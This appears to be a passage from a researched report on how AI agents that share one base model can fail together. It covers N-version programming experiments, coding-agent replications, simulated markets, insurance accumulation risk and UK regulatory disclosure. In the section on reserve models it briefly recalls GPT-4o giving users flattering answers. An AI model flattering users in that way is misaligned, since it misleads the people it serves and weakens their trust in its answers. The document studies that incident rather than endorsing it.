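In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, the researchers calculate the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. They compare this share with the one expected from the other models' answers, to account for wrong answers that many models tend to give. Using this method on one model under many sets of instructions would show how much its copies differ.

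Answering questions is a limited test of an agent. A rebooking agent also has tools, a memory and several chances to notice a mistake. One customer's copy may check connection times with an airline's software while another's relies on the model alone. Few studies seem to vary these conditions across many copies, though such studies would probably be more relevant to deployed agents than another comparison of leaderboard answers.

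### Does ordinary overlap predict rare failures?

Agents whose failures show little correlation in ordinary use can still all fail together in a rare event. Suppose copies of a model fail independently on 1 percent of ordinary inputs, but one input in a million makes every copy fail. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the correlation ρ is about 0.0001. A test of 10,000 typical inputs would have only a 1 percent chance of including the one that triggers the shared failure, so it would most likely find no correlation. If a storm or blackout then caused every agent to receive that input, they would all fail.

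A high ordinary correlation isn't a reliable guide either. Two models may both do poorly on the same difficult algebra but respond quite differently to a blackout. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how joint failure varies across inputs. Developers need to know θ for the particular trigger, which can't be inferred from an average over other inputs.

Even on ordinary questions, correlations between pairs of models can be a poor guide to how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Chen studied 67 models and the share of questions that all of them get wrong. A system that picks one of the models' answers will always get those questions wrong. The trade website TeckNexus reports that, based on the correlations between pairs, all the models were expected to fail on 2.3 percent of the questions in MATH-500,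 a mathematics test, but they all failed on 5.2 percent.

We would expect this if nearly every model fails the same few questions. In the statistics, two models that both fail one of these questions look the same as two that happen to fail together on any other. Only 26 questions make up the 5.2 percent of 500, so a few faulty questions or answer keys could account for part of the gap. The test also uses familiar kinds of mathematics problems, so the error could be larger or smaller for situations outside the models' training.

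Writers on this subject sometimes go further than the evidence. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Gradient Institute, which also produced Reid and colleagues' report, warns that an unusual case could make all agents on one model fail at once. It cites Kim and colleagues' comparison of over 350 models as evidence that is starting to confirm the pattern. The warning is plausible, but that comparison used ordinary multiple-choice questions and résumés, and didn't test many copies of one model on an unusual case. To test the warning, researchers would have to choose unusual situations deliberately, run many differently configured copies through each one, and report what share failed.

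## Does using different models help?

Dividing agents among several models limits a failure only if the models don't all go wrong in the same situation. Engineers relied on a similar assumption decades ago when they used separately written versions of critical programs. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. Swedish railways did the same for signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

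Predictions of how well this would work usually assumed that the programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee had explained why the programs probably wouldn't, but had little data. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly.

### Twenty-seven programs, one million tests

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

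Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

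About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs had to use. Programmers from different universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

Voting still helped a lot. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority of a group of three failed on about 40, making the group roughly 17 times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed on only about 1 input in a million.

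### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and the problem was too small. In an experiment at UCLA with six programs, Avizienis and Lyu had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

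In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The six-program experiment published no failure rates. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

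According to the reply, a later experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with both Knight and his critic Kelly among the authors. This makes it hard to dismiss the original result as a product of careless students.

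A stronger objection, from Joseph, is that a vote gives a wrong result only if most of the programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every case in which most of the programs failed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Which definition is better depends on what the system can safely do when its programs disagree. A railway signal can turn red, but a robotaxi that stopped in a junction whenever two models disagreed would repeat the trouble of the San Francisco blackout.

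### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of the 48 failed together 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

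Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Using a different agent system helped only slightly. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 55 percent of pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65 percent of pairs from the same system.

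Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence for using several versions. But one poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

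### How joint failure can fall below the independent rate

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same general way and so find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods. Let θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*) be the chances that versions developed by methods A and B fail on input *x*. Then

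P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive if both methods tend to struggle with the same inputs and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. With a single method, it becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which can't be negative.

Suppose half of a travel company's bookings depend on telling airports apart and half depend on time zones. Model A is weak on airports and model B on time zones, and agents fail independently within each kind of booking.

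| | Airport bookings | Time-zone bookings | All bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A fails | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Model B fails | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Two agents on model A both fail | 3.24% | 0.04% | 1.64% |
| One agent on each model, both fail | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

If failures were independent across all bookings, two agents would both fail on 1 percent of them. Two agents on the same model both fail more often than this, and two agents on different models both fail less often.

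How much the company gains depends on how it uses the two models. If model B checks every booking that model A makes, only 0.36 percent of bookings are wrong in a way that both models miss. However, one model is right and the other wrong on about 19 percent of bookings, and somebody has to settle those. If the company instead gives half its customers model A and half model B, the average failure rate stays at 10 percent but varies less with the kind of booking. When a storm produces only airport bookings, 10 percent of agents fail, rather than 18 percent with model A alone or 2 percent with model B alone.

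Real models probably don't complement each other this neatly. In the study of generated code discussed earlier, even the least similar pair of models failed together more often than independent models would. Independence is even harder to check when failures are rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

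Knight and Leveson recommended looking for common failure modes and changing designs to remove them, as hardware engineers do, instead of relying on chance to make programs different. A developer applying this to AI agents would choose a second model by testing whether it handles a particular trigger differently, rather than picking one because another company made it.

### What can differ between agents?

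A company can also vary other things besides the model, and each separates different flaws.

| What differs | Flaws it could separate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Those from one company's training, updates or outages | Models from different companies share somewhat fewer errors, but still many |
| Training data | Missing knowledge and common misconceptions | Sharing data made systems fail the same people, but few tests vary the data of large models |
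| Instructions | Misreadings of one customer's wording | Varied prompts barely changed which inputs made generated code fail |
| Tools | Mistakes that a fixed rule can catch, such as an impossible connection time | Plausible, with little direct testing on agents |
| Information sources | Errors in one feed or file | False comments shown to every simulated trader made their mistakes coincide |
| Fallback | Harm from every agent stopping or asking for help at once | Robotaxi stoppages, but no controlled comparison |
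| Timing | Faulty updates and actions that overload something shared | CrowdStrike's simultaneous release, and simulated markets |

Models from different providers may still be trained on much the same data, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends measuring how independent each pair of systems is by planting known flaws and counting how many both miss.

Ghanem also argues that a fixed rule or a mathematical proof doesn't share a language model's blind spots, at least for the mistakes it covers. In the snowstorm example, a ten-line program that rejects any connection between two airports less than three hours apart would have caught every impossible booking, while a second language model might have approved them all. But someone has to think of a mistake before they can write a rule against it, so rules are least useful against surprising flaws.

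One copy of a program can sometimes keep working when an identical copy fails, if their circumstances differ. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, which ran the same software on two machines. The second machine kept the system going through 82 percent of software-caused failures, because many faults appeared only when memory and running programs were in a particular state. In a separate experiment, two researchers slightly changed inputs that had made the 1986 missile programs fail. With the changed inputs, the programs failed again between 0 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the fault. Rewording a request to an agent might therefore avoid a flaw that depends on the exact wording, but it wouldn't help if the model has wrongly learned that two airports are the same place.

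Giving agents different fallbacks may be the most neglected option. When cars lose contact, a company could have some pull over and others continue slowly to a depot, if both are safe, rather than have them all stop. This doesn't require a second model, but the company has to test each fallback with many cars at once.

### Agreeing too easily

Using different models should also help when agents need to make different choices, for example to avoid sending every stranded traveller to the same train. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues described earlier, 301 people each answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, under one of the three reward conditions shown below. Each of the 16 models answered every question 50 times in each condition.

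The table gives the chance that two participants gave the same answer, averaged over the questions.

| | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Using two different models cut unwanted agreement from 27 to 9 percent, but it also reduced successful matching from 72 to 53 percent. Agents sometimes need to match, as when robotaxis from different companies meet at a dark junction and need the same rule about who goes first.

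Participants who can't communicate can avoid making the same choice by having different tendencies or by choosing at random. The models randomised poorly. They differed more often when told to list many valid answers and pick one at random. Raising the temperature also helped them differ, though it made them worse at matching. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy of itself made little difference on average.

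A developer can avoid this weakness more cheaply than by hiring a second provider. If ten trains are equally good, an ordinary random number generator can choose one for each traveller. Any two travellers will then get the same train only 10 percent of the time, even if all the agents run on one model. This works only if the developer foresees that the agents will compete for the same thing.

Individual models differed widely from the averages. When differing was rewarded, copies of Gemma3-27B still agreed 93 percent of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 percent of the time. Models that reason before answering were generally better at differing. The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better. The instructions for matching and differing also told the models to think thoroughly, but the instructions for giving any valid answer did not, so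 the reward may not explain all of the change between conditions. Copies and different models received the same instructions, so the comparison between them is unaffected.

### Which measures reduced simultaneous selling?

Choosing a city is harmless, but selling shares at the same time as everyone else can cause a crash. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates agents that manage clients' savings, using returns from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. In the main version, agents manage 5 percent of the market, and about 80 percent of them use one provider's model, to match that provider's share of chatbot use in September 2026.

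Each agent forms opinions about shares, adjusts the client's portfolio and runs an automatic risk check every day. Half the agents reduce a client's holdings when prices become too volatile. About 30 percent halve the holdings when the client's portfolio has fallen 15 percent from its peak. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days, and used the fall that was exceeded in only 1 percent of cases.

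| Measure | Change in worst-case selling | Change in clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Much more personal opinions | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
| Large random changes to opinions | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
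| A daily limit on agents' trading after heavy selling | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| The last three measures together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

Dividing the agents equally among ten model providers made no difference because their opinions mostly led them to move money from one share to another. Market-wide selling came from the agents' risk rules, which responded to the same falling prices whatever model an agent used. Giving the agents different settings for these rules, such as selling at different levels of volatility, worked much better. Randomly changing the agents' opinions worked worst because it caused a lot of pointless trading.

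The best way to separate the agents depended on the rule. When all the agents responded to volatility, different settings reduced the worst selling by 65 percent, and slower trading reduced it by 19 percent. When they all responded to their clients' losses, slower trading reduced the worst selling by 34 percent, while different settings had no clear effect. Clients held different mixes of shares and cash, so their losses already reached the limit at different times.

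Kohli concludes that the combined measures have no measurable cost to clients, but the estimates don't rule out a loss. In checks with other assumptions, the effect on clients ranged from a loss of about 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7, and none of these estimates was clearly different from zero. The selling fell by 59 to 70 percent in every check, so that result is more reliable, at least within the simulation.

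The number of providers mattered much more when one provider's model was wrong. Kohli made all the agents on a single model too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05 percent when 80 percent of the agents used that model, but by only 0.19 percent when 10 percent did. When every provider's model received the same false signal, the market fell by about 1.2 or 1.3 percent whether or not one provider dominated.

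With ten providers, there are also ten chances for such a flaw. If each provider had one at a different time, the ten falls of 0.19 percent would add up to 1.9 percent, more than the single fall of 1.05 percent. As in the earlier ten-model calculation, using ten providers helps avoid one very large loss but doesn't reduce the total loss.

Kohli's finding that using several providers doesn't reduce market-wide selling partly follows from the simulation's design. Every agent has the same kinds of risk rule, and changing its provider changes only its opinions. If real providers' agents designed their own risk rules, using several providers might help. The simulated agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, although Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real models. The study is a preprint by one author, and there are no large-scale records of real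 agents' trading to compare it with. It gives stronger evidence that companies should look for causes of shared behaviour other than the model than that the choice of model is unimportant.

### What does diversity cost?

A second model is often weaker than the first. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, and the best model makes one harmful mistake in every 1,000. If the company moves half the tasks to a model that makes two in every 1,000, the daily total rises from 10 mistakes to 15. A flaw in one model can then affect only half the agents, but the second model also has its own rare flaws.

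Using different models can still be worthwhile if one large failure is much worse than two half its size. It often is, because a surge of failures can overwhelm the people who help with them, as in the travel company's queue. If each mistake does the same damage however many others happen that day, as with small refundable overcharges, the company would gain nothing by paying for different models.

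Using several models also requires more testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 46,000 tests without a failure give 99 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If a company divided those tests equally among ten models, it could claim with the same confidence only that each model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Both claims hold only if the tests resemble real use, and tests of ordinary tasks don't resemble a rare storm or blackout.

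Each model also needs its own repairs, and the company learns more slowly when failures are scattered across models, as in the ten-model calculation. Its engineers have to follow several providers' updates and retest instructions, which may work well on one model and badly on another. If they know the main model thoroughly and the backup only slightly, the backup may cause most of the problems.

Aircraft makers faced similar drawbacks and made different choices. Airbus put diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing used different types of processor in the 777 but decided against diverse software, because keeping the programming teams separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues found no reports of a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in safety-critical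 systems with diverse software, but they found too little published data to show that diversity achieved more than the same effort spent on other precautions.

### When is one well-tested model the better choice?

Using one model is usually better when agents meet its flaws at different times and the developer can fix those flaws quickly. It is also better when the alternatives are much weaker, when agents must follow the same convention to work together, or when a single failure can cause most of the harm, as with a leaked customer database.

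Adding a second model helps little if the same situation would make both fail. If both rely on the same false price feed, a second feed is more useful. If both are safe until they lose contact with their operators, the company running the agents should improve what they do when contact is lost. It can also stagger updates, as CrowdStrike now does, and vary when the agents act, neither of which requires a different model.

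Using several models is most justified when many agents could meet a trigger at the same time, the harm grows faster than the number of failures, and tests show that the models respond differently to that trigger. It also helps if agents on the unaffected models can take over the work. Before paying for a second provider, the company should test both models in the same simulated storm or blackout. If both strand the same travellers, the company would do better to spend the money on more support staff.

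As a compromise, some companies may do best to run nearly all their agents on one model and keep another tested and ready, much as maize breeders still had lines with normal cytoplasm. A company can switch models much faster than seed firms could switch seed, but only after somebody notices that the main model is failing. A reserve model would have been useful during the days when GPT-4o gave users flattering answers, but it wouldn't help against a flaw that does all its damage in the first ten minutes.

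## Can insurers and regulators see the concentration in advance?

A company can keep a suitable reserve model only if it knows which model its agents run on. Insurers and regulators have a harder task, because they need to know what thousands of companies' agents have in common.

### What accumulation risk does to an insurer's capital

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. In any one year, premiums from the many customers who lose nothing pay for the few who lose a lot. Accumulation risk is the danger that one event will bring claims on many policies. That year's premiums may then not cover the claims, even if the average loss stays the same.

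Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $1 million if a company's AI agents cause serious harm. On average, 1 percent of the policies produce a claim each year, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. It wants enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 250, and its investors want a 10 percent annual return on that capital.

| How the claims arise | Expected claims per year | Claims in a 1-in-250 year | Capital needed beyond expected claims | Premium per policy, before other costs |
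|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $19 million | $9 million | $10,900 |
| Mostly independently, but once in 200 years an event hits the 400 customers of one model provider | $10 million | About $400 million | About $390 million | About $49,000 |
| All together, once in 100 years | $10 million | $1 billion | $990 million | $109,000 |

If all the claims arrive together, a company would have to pay $109,000 a year for a policy that pays out $10,000 a year on average, and hardly anyone would buy it. Selling ten times as many policies would cut the capital per policy from $9,000 to less than $3,000 if claims were independent, but it would barely help if one event still affected the same share of customers.

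Real insurers can do better than this by also covering unrelated risks, such as house fires, or by passing some of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. But the reinsurer has to find out how much of the same risk it has taken on from other insurers.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, prove a similar limit for harm from agents. The average harm per agent in the worst outcomes cannot fall below a certain level, however large the fleet.

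The result depends on the shared model exposing every agent to a common shock. For accidents, Nagaraj and Lee also assume that the trigger reaches the whole fleet at a time that nothing in the fleet influences. If differences in instructions or tools protected half the agents, the floor would be lower. For attacks, they argue that a larger fleet raises the floor, but only if the attacker's reward grows with the fleet and the cost of the attack doesn't.

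An insurer can't set a premium from this theory because all its numbers are illustrative. The floor could be enormous or trivial, and Nagaraj and Lee call measuring it the central open problem. Their argument about incentives may be more useful in practice. When failures can spread between companies, each company spends too little on prevention because others bear part of the harm, which gives regulators a reason to step in.

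### What would an insurer need to know?

As noted earlier, Trout and colleagues distinguish three sources of accumulation risk. Each requires different information.

| Source | Example | What the insurer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | A flaw in one provider's model | Which customers depend on that provider, directly or through others |
| Correlation | A court ruling that makes AI developers liable for more kinds of harm | Which customers the ruling affects, whoever supplies them |
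| Systemic interaction | Two banks' agents reacting to each other's trades | Which agents deal with one another |

Correlated losses can be serious even without a shared supplier. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the general liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

They estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80 percent of the market for base models that companies use through an online connection. They give two reasons why a failure at one provider might not affect all its customers: customers may have backup models from other providers, and each provider offers several families of models, such as fast, light models and slower reasoning models, which fail in different ways.

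The point about model families is plausible, but Trout and colleagues don't measure how differently the families fail. Kim and colleagues' comparison of leaderboard answers, discussed earlier, gives some reason for caution, because models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies.

According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of agents rely on the same providers, cloud companies, tools or data sources. Insurers know little even about their own policies. As of March 2026, over 90 percent of their exposure to agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that don't mention AI but may still cover its mistakes.

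Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about what insurers could learn. They point out that by the 1970s nuclear insurers rated the risk of accidents remarkably accurately despite very little data, and they partly credit on-site inspections. Nuclear plants are much easier to find and count than agents, though. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for agents and would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

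### Exclusions and new cover

Many insurers have begun to exclude AI from their existing policies. Trout and colleagues report that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed clauses that, from January 2026, let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions. US regulators have so far approved over 80 percent of such exclusions.

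A few specialist insurers now offer explicit cover for AI, as an add-on to a cyber policy or as a separate policy with a limit of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much. They describe today's policies as expensive and often narrow.

They recommend that insurers control accumulation risk by excluding, at least for now, losses caused by the model provider, such as outages or defects in the base model. This is sensible for the insurer, but it removes cover for the failures customers can do least to prevent. The exclusion is also hard to apply. After the snowstorm, the insurer might blame the base model for confusing two airports, while the travel company might blame its own missing check on connection times. Trout and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to tell such causes apart without detailed logs.

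Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one loss. Suppose the travel company's agents cost 400 customers $5,000 each, and the company's policy pays at most $1 million per loss. If each mistake is a separate loss, the policy covers the whole $2 million, but if they are all one loss, it covers only half. With a $10,000 deductible per loss, the company would collect nothing for 400 separate losses but still $1 million for a single one. Insurers and their customers have fought over how a policy defines a loss before, when billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two.

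Excluding a risk from coverage doesn't reduce the risk, and gives insurers less reason to find out where it is. Trout and colleagues would prefer insurers to cover AI explicitly, report that business separately and pay for models of AI catastrophes. The US government could encourage this at little cost. It already asks insurers that cover terrorism to model one specified attack each year, and could choose one that involves AI.

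### What do the British surveys measure?

Financial regulators have published some of the few figures on how companies depend on model suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presents a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Each firm listed its top three outside suppliers of cloud services, models and data. The three leading model suppliers made up 44 percent of all the model suppliers named, up from 18 percent in 2022. The equivalent figures in 2024 were 73 percent for cloud services and 33 percent for data.

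The 44 percent is a share of mentions, not of models in use. If every firm did 90 percent of its AI work with the same supplier but also named two minor ones, the main supplier would get only a third of the mentions. The survey also covered many kinds of AI. Base models accounted for 17 percent of uses, so the leading suppliers were not necessarily selling language models.

The newer edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October 2026 and drew responses from 196 firms. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives these figures:

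| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top three model suppliers | 44% of suppliers named | 54% of reported relationships with suppliers of models through an online connection |
| Top three cloud suppliers | 73% of suppliers named | 79% of reported relationships |
| AI systems or uses from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Generative AI or base models | 17% of uses | 56% of systems |

The rise from 44 to 54 percent may partly reflect the different questions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the group of respondents changed too, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey.

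Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, a larger share than for AI systems overall. Many firms also called their cloud suppliers critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them, so most haven't found out whether they could cope without them.

In the same survey, 80 percent of firms said they had deployed agents, but only 2 percent had given them broad autonomy. Most agents recommend actions that people approve and carry out. That should limit the damage from a shared flaw for now, unless people approve the recommendations without checking them.

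### Central banks and agents that react alike

Central banks worry that agents could make a market crisis worse by all reacting in the same way. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that this could happen if agents "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*, speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra). She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

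Breeden wants authorities to assume that simultaneous disruption at many firms is more likely than they have so far assumed. She also asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, and whether markets need a way to stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse. Stock exchanges already halt trading in some circumstances, but someone would still have to decide quickly whether prices were falling because of faulty models or for a good reason.

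The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, to simulate herding, in which traders all move the same way. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announces an artificial market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The researchers will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. Breeden said the work could also explore whether agents' goals should take account of the public interest.

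The project began in June 2026, and BIS lists it as ongoing. It could fill a gap left by the simulated markets discussed earlier if it also compares managers that all use one model with managers that use several. Otherwise, it may show that language models herd more than fixed rules do, but not how much a shared model contributes.

In April 2026, Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's description of the Bank's approach to AI as "wait and see". In her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she says the Bank is adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyberattacks and operational failures. A group of outside experts that the Bank set up with the FCA is also studying concentration among model providers. The Bank can run the AI scenarios without a complete map of who uses which model, although a map would make them more realistic.

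### Why a supplier list can miss a shared model

Suppose a bank buys software for fraud checks, customer service, coding and legal research, each from a different company. If three of the companies use the same base model, a flaw in that model could affect three of the four products. The bank's list of suppliers wouldn't show the shared model, and a supplier might also change models without telling the bank.

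Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated firm may not know about risks in the AI it buys. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or they may not know about the risk. The risk may also arise only when several suppliers' products work together, so nobody could have reported it beforehand. In the 2024 survey, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The Bank of England attributes this largely to models from outside suppliers. Firms also expected "hidden" models, embedded in other products, to be among the fastest-growing risks.

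Model providers could supply much of the missing information, since they know which companies pay for access to their models. If three providers hold over 80 percent of the market, a regulator could learn more by asking those three than by surveying thousands of customers. But a provider may not know which banks use a software company's product built on its model, and models that anyone can download have no customer list.

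Even a complete list of models wouldn't show how similarly they fail. Three equally used models with a failure correlation ρ of 0.5 count as only 1.5 independent models under the formula for the effective number of agents. Three models that all misjudge the same storm could therefore satisfy a rule that no provider may supply more than a third of agents. A regulator would have to test the models to find ρ, preferably on the kind of event it fears.

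### Which duties require disclosure?

The closest duty is in the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to regulators. The register can reveal dependence on a supplier before anything fails, but it lists contracts, not base models, and doesn't measure how similar two suppliers' models are.

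Most other disclosure duties apply after an incident. Trout and colleagues list US rules for reporting cyber incidents and EU AI Act provisions for reporting serious AI incidents, and note that much of the information under the AI Act will go only to authorities. Such reports can help prevent later failures but not the first one.

| British measure | What it requires | Does it reveal a shared model beforehand? |
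|---|---|---|
| Survey by the Bank of England and the FCA | Nothing, since firms take part voluntarily | Only broad shares among the firms that answer |
| FCA's examples of good practice | Firms should understand their reliance on suppliers, including on a single model | To the firm itself, if it can find out |
| FCA incident reporting | Firms will have to report significant AI failures and near misses | No, unless a small failure exposes the model first |
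| Regime for critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury designates come under direct oversight | Possibly, for those suppliers |

*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the 2026 survey as voluntary. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) contains the examples of good practice, and The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports the expectation about reliance on a single model. A firm can understand its dependence on a model without disclosing it, so the FCA could find every firm's own assessment satisfactory without noticing that they all depend on the same model.

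The regime for critical third parties could be more powerful, but Breeden confirmed in April that the Treasury hadn't yet designated any supplier. The parliamentary committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The regime deals with failures or disruption of a supplier's services, which clearly includes outages. It is less clear whether that includes a model that keeps answering but gives every bank the same bad advice.

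A more useful rule would require firms to tell regulators which base model and version each important agent uses, what data it relies on, and what it does when the model is unavailable. Regulators should probably keep the combined list confidential, because it would show attackers which model to study. They could use the list to choose agents from different firms and run them all through the same simulated event.
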